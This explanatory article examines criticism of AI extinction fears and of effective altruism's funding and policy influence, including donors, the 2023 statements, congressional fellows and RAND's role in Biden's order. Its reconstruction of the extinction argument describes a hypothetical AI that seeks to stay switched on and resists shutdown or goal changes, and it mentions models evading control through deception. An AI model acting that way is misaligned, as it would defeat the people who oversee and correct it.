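# Criticism of AI extinction concerns and of effective altruism's influence on AI policy

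## What is the fear that AI could end humanity, and what is effective altruism?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. For a long time, mainly novelists, a few mathematicians and small internet communities discussed the idea. In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers publicly endorsed it, and it has since influenced laws, government institutes, philanthropy and the companies' internal rules. Critics object to the idea, the people who hold it, and how governments and companies use it. Many of their objections concern effective altruism, a movement that began around 2010 and uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Part of that movement prioritizes AI risk.

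The fear that AI could end humanity is much older than effective altruism. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, traces it to the fiction of Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920), and to the computer scientist Alan Turing in 1951. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people might fail to give a machine the purpose they really wanted. A few years later, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve itself could surpass its makers very quickly. The best-known modern treatments are by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (*Superintelligence*, 2014) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

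### The extinction argument

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument from the work of Bostrom, Russell and others. They leave out competition between developers, which public versions rely on heavily. With competition added, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems come to outperform people at nearly everything that confers power, such as planning, science, persuasion and programming. The leading companies are already trying to build such systems. Recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, might make the last stretch short.
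2. Nobody knows how to set the goals of such a system reliably. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and found that he could not eat. To take a humbler case from Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, a program told to maximise its score in a racing game might drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course.
3. Whatever goal a system ends up with, certain intermediate aims help it along: staying switched on, acquiring resources, keeping the goal unchanged. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It requires no fear of death, only the fact that a system that has stopped running cannot finish its task.
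4. Companies and governments deploy the systems anyway, because each expects its rivals to. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies worry about "a winner-take-all competition".
5. People notice that something is wrong and try to shut the system down or change its goals. The system resists, since either step would defeat the goal it has, and its greater abilities allow it to anticipate theirs. Humanity loses control for good. Extinction could then follow without any malice, much as humans have driven other species out of existence while pursuing something else.

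Even without a rogue system, someone could cause a catastrophe by using AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Most of the dispute, though, is about loss of control.

People who accept the argument differ widely in how confident they are. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) contrasts Yudkowsky, who thinks that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone, with Bostrom, who considers the outcome open and therefore worth preparing for. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned from a large group of experts, is more reserved than either. It lists extinction among the hypothesised outcomes of losing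 control, but adds that researchers have described how one would lead to the other only "in broad strokes". It also points out that computer viruses have spread beyond anyone's control for decades without bringing down the internet.

### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Scholars at Oxford, including the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, formalised the idea. They drew on Peter Singer, who had argued in 1972 that a stranger's distance from us makes no difference to our duty to help. The standard example is the insecticide-treated bednet. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, estimates that saving a child's life with nets costs about $5,500 on average. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, compares this with the $1 million or more that governments of rich countries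 typically spend to save one life, a ratio of about 180 to one.

The movement applies the same kind of comparison to whole causes. Its members favour problems that are large in scale, neglected by others and tractable, meaning that extra work would help. Few problems are larger in scale than a danger to everyone alive. As evidence of neglect, *Effective altruism in depth* counts only a few thousand researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values, compared with hundreds of thousands or more who make the systems more powerful. Tractability is harder to show. The introduction cites a best-selling book, a research centre at Berkeley and alignment teams at the big laboratories, but these are evidence of activity more than of progress.

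Effective altruists extend their reasoning from proven remedies to uncertain catastrophes by using expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) state in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that if the loss is large enough, even a slight reduction of a small probability is worth a great deal. About 8 billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving 8,000 children with bednets would cost about $44 million, so by this reckoning any project that achieved the cut for less would be a better use of money. GiveWell can draw on field evidence about malaria, but nobody can measure how much a research grant changes the probability of extinction, and people disagree widely about how large that probability is.

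Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, or most heavily in its strong form. MacAskill argued for it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) from three premises: future people matter, there could be a great many of them, and we can affect how their lives go. If extinction would also prevent all those lives, the calculation above should count far more than 8 billion people, and almost any reduction in risk looks worth funding. But that calculation included only people now alive, so someone who thinks the risk is substantial can reach the same priority without longtermism. Not every effective altruist shares that priority, and many still work on malaria, pandemics or factory farming.

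### Effective altruists, rationalists and scientists

Critics often speak of the people who fear AI as one movement, when they came to the subject by at least three roads.

The rationalist community, which is older than effective altruism, formed around Yudkowsky and LessWrong, an online forum whose members try to reason better, mostly by studying cognitive biases and probability. Charity was not part of its founding purpose. In 2000, about a decade before effective altruism had a name, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute at first hoped to work out how to build a "friendly" AI. By 2024 its leaders had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone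 Dies*.

Rationalists and effective altruists nonetheless mix through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied these channels in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* and concluded that the overlapping circles have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Donors helped bring them together, notably Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until the exchange went bankrupt in 2022.

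Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio made their names in AI research, not on LessWrong or in effective altruism. Both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google, mainly to speak freely. He and Bengio wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) with other prominent academics, such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Dawn Song of Berkeley, and the journal *Science* published the final version in 2024. Their argument is not wholly separate from the one made in those communities, however, since Swoboda and colleagues cite Bengio's work alongside Bostrom's for the same two routes to extinction. Russell is harder to place, because he is a leading AI scientist but *Effective altruism in depth* presents the research centre he founded at Berkeley as one of the movement's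 successes.

### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety, as the term is used in this dispute, is the research and advocacy field concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, while AI ethics is concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that the simplest definition of safety would cover any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, but that many people in the field do not talk as if it did. Someone jailed because of a faulty facial-recognition system might reasonably call that a safety problem.

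Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024) that people in AI safety and AI ethics disagree most deeply about a factual question, how likely AI systems are to escape human control. People in AI safety generally expect that systems capable of this will eventually be possible, while people in AI ethics mostly consider the prospect negligible for the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. Safety researchers tend to count benefits across the greatest number of people, including future ones, while ethics researchers give priority to those who bear the heaviest burdens now. The two sides are closer on policy than their quarrels suggest, since neither trusts companies to regulate themselves and both support many of the same rules.

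However, they seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword, and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. That figure overstates the divide, because about half of the researchers with two or more papers had published on terms from both lists. The "safety" category also includes ordinary engineering topics such as robustness, so it doesn't measure how many people fear extinction.

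### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Fortune (2023) described the institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, as among the most vocal in calling for AI regulation. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Developers were to use the pause to work on shared safety protocols, overseen by independent auditors. The letter also called for lasting measures, including new regulators, liability for harm and the tracking of large computing clusters. It did not call for a pause on AI research in general, and the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling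 for a Pause* (2023) explained that products already on the market were also excluded.

More than 1,100 people signed the letter early on, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The total later passed 31,000. Signing did not necessarily mean endorsing the extinction argument, since the letter also raised propaganda and the loss of jobs. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, wrote to 143 early signatories and heard back from 37. Almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcome. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line" and had signed to say that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The sample is small and the paper was not peer-reviewed, but the students quote many signatories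 by name, and those signatories approved what the students wrote.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second statement, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

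The sentence committed its signatories to very little. It proposed no pause, law or budget, and it did not specify how AI might cause extinction. This made it easy for people with different fears to sign, and for executives to sign while continuing to build AI. The press release added that the harms AI already causes also need attention. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline that same day whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, launching a statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

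### Four kinds of critic

Critics concerned with present harms, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, argue that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI systems are already hurting. Some, as in *Whose Safety?* (2026), also argue that the safety field has roots in eugenics.

Investors and politicians who oppose regulation, and some executives, see the fear as a speculative pretext for rules that would slow innovation and let competitors take the lead. Their most enthusiastic allies are the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible.

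Scientists who doubt the argument think at least one of its steps fails. One of them, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

The remaining critics share the fear but reject the response to it. Some think safety-minded people should never have helped build the technology. Others object that a technical community warned of the danger before it had built a broad coalition to act on the warning, as a writer for Transformer argued in *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

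## Who pays for work on AI extinction risk?

Four technology fortunes have supplied much of the philanthropic money for work on AI extinction risk. The largest belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds dozens of groups each year. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made one very large gift in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried gave heavily until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in 2022.

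The field began with much less. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to a small group of private donors and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel. (Campos is not a neutral observer, as he founded SaferAI, a group that Tallinn supports.)

### The donors and their sums

Moskovitz and Tuna give through a foundation, Good Ventures. It has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so the couple work with Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker they co-founded, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into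 the subject, for instance through training and fellowships. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures may exclude policy grants, in which case Coefficient's spending on AI risk is higher.

AI safety's share of Coefficient's budget is also growing. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put its total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, so AI safety received roughly a third. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. AI safety's share would then be about half. Coefficient's other large causes include global health and animal welfare.

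Tallinn gives on a smaller scale, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* listed $34.33 million, about a tenth of what Coefficient committed to AI safety that year. For 2026 the fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million.

Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute was in cryptocurrency. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt valued it at more than half a billion dollars in the Freethink essay *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Bankman-Fried's main vehicle was the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and had committed more than $130 million across several causes by the middle of the year.

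Because there are so few donors, some organisations depend almost entirely on one. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, Weiss-Blatt reported that the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence extinction statement, got over 90 percent of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

### How Weiss-Blatt reached a billion dollars

Critics often say that effective altruists have spent more than $1 billion on the fear of AI. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited Weiss-Blatt's research when he attacked what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Eva Roytburg, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, 2025).

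Weiss-Blatt's first total, in the December 2023 Techdirt article, was half a billion dollars since 2014. She took her data from the websites of effective altruist organisations and from public donation databases. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller effective altruist grantmaker. She left out grants for near-term concerns such as privacy, fairness, disinformation and the labour market.

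She then raised the total in a post on X (copied in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*). By then there was a second summary of the public data, with a total of $883 million. Neither summary included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, so she added it to both and got about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

That addition is the weakest part of the count, because it combines grants that funders have paid out with a gift that one organisation has received. The institute can spend Buterin's money over many years, and it works on nuclear weapons as well as AI. The value of a cryptocurrency gift also depends heavily on the day it is priced. Weiss-Blatt's December 2023 article relied on sources that did not yet include the gift. It credited Elon Musk with nearly 90 percent of the institute's funds, which cannot be true of its total funding if Buterin gave it $665 million.

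A narrower definition gives a much smaller total. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of algorithms, counted $336 million from Open Philanthropy for safety research focused on alignment. But recent growth in funding has changed the total more than any choice of definition, and Weiss-Blatt's figure of "more than $1 billion" is now too low, whatever the flaws in her method. Coefficient's commitments for 2024 and 2025 come to $519 million, more than her first total for the whole field over nearly a decade. If it reaches $1 billion in 2026, Coefficient alone will have committed about $1.5 billion in three years.

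Weiss-Blatt also infers from the funding that the hundreds of groups on her map of the field form a top-down movement with no grassroots, as she told Eva Roytburg. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". The funding records support Weiss-Blatt's claim that many groups rely on the same few people. They are weaker evidence of coordination, since university laboratories, bloggers and campaigners can receive money from the same donor without working together.

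The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to the spending by the movement's own standard. He calculated that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 people from malaria; GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life puts the figure at about 91,000. By the expected-value calculations effective altruists use, the grants would have done as much good if they had cut the chance of extinction by about eleven in a million, but nobody knows whether they did.

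### Where Tallinn's money went in 2025

Tallinn leaves much of the choice of recipients to others. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked each of twelve evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, to estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation as its funding rose. Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator, software combined their estimates, and he could adjust the final amounts. The selection below shows the range of recipients.

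| Recipient | Main activity | Recommended | Part that depends on matching donations |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts of AI development | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | Polling and policy advocacy | $1,635,000 | None |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Research and advocacy for halting superintelligence | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| SecureDNA | Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences | $1,500,000 | None |
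| Lightcone Infrastructure | Running the LessWrong forum | $1,311,000 | $500,000 |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of hazardous AI behaviour | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Policy research | $1,022,000 | $22,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Placing and funding journalists | $783,000 | $200,000 |
| METR | Testing AI models for dangerous abilities | $548,000 | $428,000 |

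Tallinn had firmly promised less than the headline total of $34.33 million, because about $9.7 million of it was in matching pledges, which recipients collect only if other donors give too. Without the matching pledges, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute could count on only $215,000. The fund introduced the pledges partly to make groups less dependent on its own process.

The field is so small that evaluators and recipients overlap. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, respectively the president and chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were evaluators in the round in which it was recommended for $1.6 million. But they sat on the main panel, which contributed only $46,000 of that. The rest came from a separate panel on freedom, whose members included the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

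The recipients differ in their politics, and some do not work on AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, was listed for $777,000, and Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, for $667,000.

### Ethics, lobbying and data centres

Tallinn's round also had a panel on fairness, which recommended $1.8 million, or about 5 percent of the total. But projects that applicants had marked as relevant to fairness received $14.3 million, or 42 percent. Most of this went to projects that applicants had also marked as relevant to freedom. The fund warned that evaluators had crossed the boundaries between panels so often that the divisions meant less than intended.

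The same difficulty affects any comparison between the two fields. Campos and Schiff point out that people in both may work on privacy, manipulation, misinformation or job losses. One of Tallinn's recipients, the Center for Humane Technology, is best known for its campaign against the harms of social media. Still, safety appears to have the richer donors. In October 2025 ten American foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a programme on AI's effects on work, education, democracy and culture. That averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient alone committed to safety in 2025. Ethics researchers also rely on university salaries and public research grants, so foundation money is only part of their funding.

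Whether the safety donors look powerful or insignificant next to the industry depends on which spending is compared. Meta reported about $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024, a seventh of Coefficient's safety commitments that year. But lobbying reports mainly cover contacts with officials and the preparation for them, while much of Coefficient's money pays for laboratory research and training. The industry also has other political money, including a super PAC into which executives and investors were putting more than $100 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*.

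Microsoft announced in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year, more than 200 times Coefficient's safety commitments for 2025. This gap supports the donors' claim that safety is neglected compared with the effort to build more powerful systems. It does not address critics' concern about influence, because money spent on data centres does not pay for drafting bills or training congressional staff, and a few million dollars can have a large effect on a policy debate with few other funders.

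### After FTX

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Groups that had hired people or started projects in expectation of that money had to find other funding. Some that had already been paid faced demands to return the money. Effective Ventures, the parent body of several leading effective altruist organisations, agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Losing one of its largest donors left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

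Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged effective altruism's reputation as well as its funding. MacAskill had encouraged him to "earn to give", or take a lucrative job in order to donate the proceeds. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven charges in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt argues that earning to give had proved open to the idea that the end justifies the means. One man's fraud cannot establish that about everyone who followed the same advice, but it did show that when a movement has a few very large donors, its reputation depends on the conduct of each.

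Funding recovered faster than many people expected. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* relayed a Financial Times article that credited the movement's revival to well-placed investments in AI. The next wave of donations may come from the AI companies' own staff. Pirate Wires (2026), in a hostile commentary, estimated that employees and founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged shares to philanthropy that would be worth well over $100 billion if the companies went public at or above their latest valuations. Semafor described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for this money.

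### Safety donors as investors in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic the next year. Donors had mixed philanthropy and investment before. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who was funding Yudkowsky's institute and became DeepMind's first investor.

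The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the accusation, based on these investments, that donors who own part of Anthropic fund groups promoting regulation that favours the company. Coefficient declined to comment to the newspaper, and Tallinn did not respond. Anthropic says that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

Bankman-Fried no longer has a financial interest in Anthropic. The FTX estate sold his companies' shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. Anthropic has since become many times more valuable, so the creditors missed most of the gain.

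The order of events counts against the idea that Tallinn and Moskovitz took up the cause to make money from Anthropic. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, but Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Tallinn's grants also do not look like attempts to protect his shares. He has funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the kind of development on which Anthropic's value depends. His 2025 round also included $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which grades the leading companies, including Anthropic, on safety.

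An investor can have a conflict of interest without having a corrupt motive, though. METR evaluates Anthropic's models and receives money from Tallinn, an Anthropic shareholder. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which have also received money from Tallinn, campaigned for a California law on frontier models that Anthropic endorsed, although the law binds Anthropic too. A group with such a donor may hesitate to publish a damaging finding even if the donor never asks it to hold back, and outsiders would not be able to tell. Giving any profits to charity would remove the personal gain but not the whole conflict, because the charity would have more to spend whenever Anthropic did well. Donations from Anthropic's staff would make the conflict worse, because employees would be paying for much of the scrutiny of their own company.

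### Grants to journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms and pays their salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* named Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian, NBC News and the Los Angeles Times among the host newsrooms. It listed Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund among Tarbell's donors, and concluded that donors were paying to place reporters who would amplify the donors' own worries.

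Tarbell says that its donors have no say over stories and that the host newsrooms keep editorial control. This answers the crudest form of the objection, that donors dictate copy, but donors can also affect coverage without interfering in individual articles. Paying for AI reporters rather than, say, housing reporters increases the amount of AI news, and Tarbell's choice of fellows affects who writes it. Foundations have long funded health and education reporting in much the same way, and the usual safeguard is to disclose the funding to readers. In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt goes further and asks journalists to find out who pays for the work of the person giving the warning whenever a story raises the fear of uncontrollable AI.

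To show that the coverage is slanted, someone would have to compare the fellows' stories with those of other reporters on the same beat. Tarbell does pay for some criticism of the safety movement. It publishes Transformer, which ran the article criticizing the movement for failing to build a broad coalition. But that article's writer shared the donors' fear of AI and disagreed only about tactics.

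## How did the concern reach governments?

Donors who worried about AI began paying for policy expertise in Washington years before most politicians took an interest. In 2019 Open Philanthropy provided nearly all the money for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, moved to the White House in 2021. When ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject at the end of 2022, Congress and the federal agencies had few people who understood it, and organisations that Open Philanthropy funded could supply some. Reporters have since documented this access in detail, but its effect on policy is harder to establish because politicians were also hearing the same warnings from famous scientists and the heads of AI companies.

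### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries, which a 1970 law allows nonprofits to do. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022, with nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Open Philanthropy listed 15 people in that first group, some working on AI and others on biosecurity.

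By the time of Politico's article, Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, prepare AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

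Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. He thought Open Philanthropy had such an interest because of its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide those ties.

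Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and does not direct fellows to particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and denied that it acted for financial gain. Both said that other groups, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

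Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview, but the invitation suggests that the programme at first sought people who already took such risks seriously.

The fellows' influence is less clear. Open Philanthropy said on its website that they would help draft legislation, and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. But Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and research. The proposal closest to what many people in the network wanted was the licensing plan, which Congress never passed. Blumenthal's office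 would not say whether its fellow was working on it.

Horizon's influence may last longer than any one bill. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable profile written for donors, noted that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon was one of several such organisations. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described a group of well-funded newcomers, most of them linked to effective altruism, some of which wanted limits on the development of advanced models.

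Even lawmakers the network reached directly did not always adopt its views. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Politico described a film screening on Capitol Hill in November 2023 at which Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute urged Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Lieu did not commit himself, and said afterwards that he was unsure whether AI posed such a grave threat. He also wondered why so few of these groups asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. Schumer told reporters that the experts at his forum had disagreed about catastrophic risk, but that such a severe danger deserved a serious look.

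An AI and biosecurity researcher, who asked Politico for anonymity for fear of losing funding, thought the network worked mainly by repeating the extinction warning until lawmakers assumed it was likely, without first asking whether the risk existed. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered that data on catastrophes that have not happened will always be limited, and that people had also dismissed his organisation's work on pandemics as speculative before Covid. He acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" about AI.

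### RAND and Biden's executive order

RAND, a think tank that has advised the federal government since the 1940s, had closer ties to both the White House and the donors. Matheny became its chief executive in 2022. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked with him in the Biden White House, and Politico described both as effective altruists. In the spring of 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, and let Matheny decide how to spend both grants. That September he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members help choose the company's directors.

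By then, Alstott was arguing for strict rules. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, explained that the document was not yet final.

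RAND had more success with the White House. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and in December Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND researchers had helped shape it. RAND's spokesman said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico's sources described "substantial" written drafts, especially for the part on safety and security.

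Both accounts appear in a hostile letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), in which Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, demanded details of RAND's role. Cruz pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate panel that September. The match suggests that RAND influenced the order, but RAND was not the only possible source. Seven AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release, so at least that idea was already in circulation.

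Liberty Nation, a conservative website, quoted an AI researcher from Politico's article who distinguished technical assistance from an "influence operation". In the researcher's view, a think tank gives technical assistance when it helps an administration draft and carry out its own priorities, but runs an influence operation when it is the first to recommend the key provisions. RAND's defence does not really answer the charge, since it admits to having made initial recommendations. But making recommendations is also a think tank's ordinary work. Hiday made this argument in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), saying that RAND does research and shares it with policymakers.

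Bordelon did not object to RAND's closeness to officials. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, he told Schreckinger (2023) that it was not unusual for people to go from the White House to a think tank that still advised it. He was more concerned about their links to an ideological movement and its money. Bordelon had obtained a recording of a meeting at which some RAND employees raised the same concern. RAND insisted that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

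Matheny and Alstott probably did not need persuading, as both had worked on dangerous technologies in government before the grants. The money probably mattered more because it let them hire people and produce more work than researchers with other priorities could. Bordelon added that Open Philanthropy attached few conditions to its grants, which made them hard to refuse, and that people at think tanks who doubted the focus on extinction were reluctant to say so publicly.

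A similar question arises over the earlier limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny, while at the White House, had recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip controls, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying him to work in the White House. Buchanan said that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The controls also had powerful supporters with no connection to effective altruism, as many national security hawks wanted to slow China's military.

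### What the executive order required

The rule that critics associated most closely with RAND required companies to report on their largest models. It applied to any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about a fifth of the higher threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. A company planning such a model had to tell the government about the training, its measures to protect the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. Unlike Alstott's proposal, the order did not create a licence or let officials stop a release.

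The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes in its definitions three examples of serious risks from a general-purpose model: it might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The last is a step in the extinction argument, but the other two would matter even to a government that had never heard of that argument.

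Safety and security was only one of the order's eight principles. The others covered innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and cooperation abroad. Even the safety principle included labelling AI-generated content. The order warned about bias in hiring, housing and healthcare, and about employers using AI for undue surveillance.

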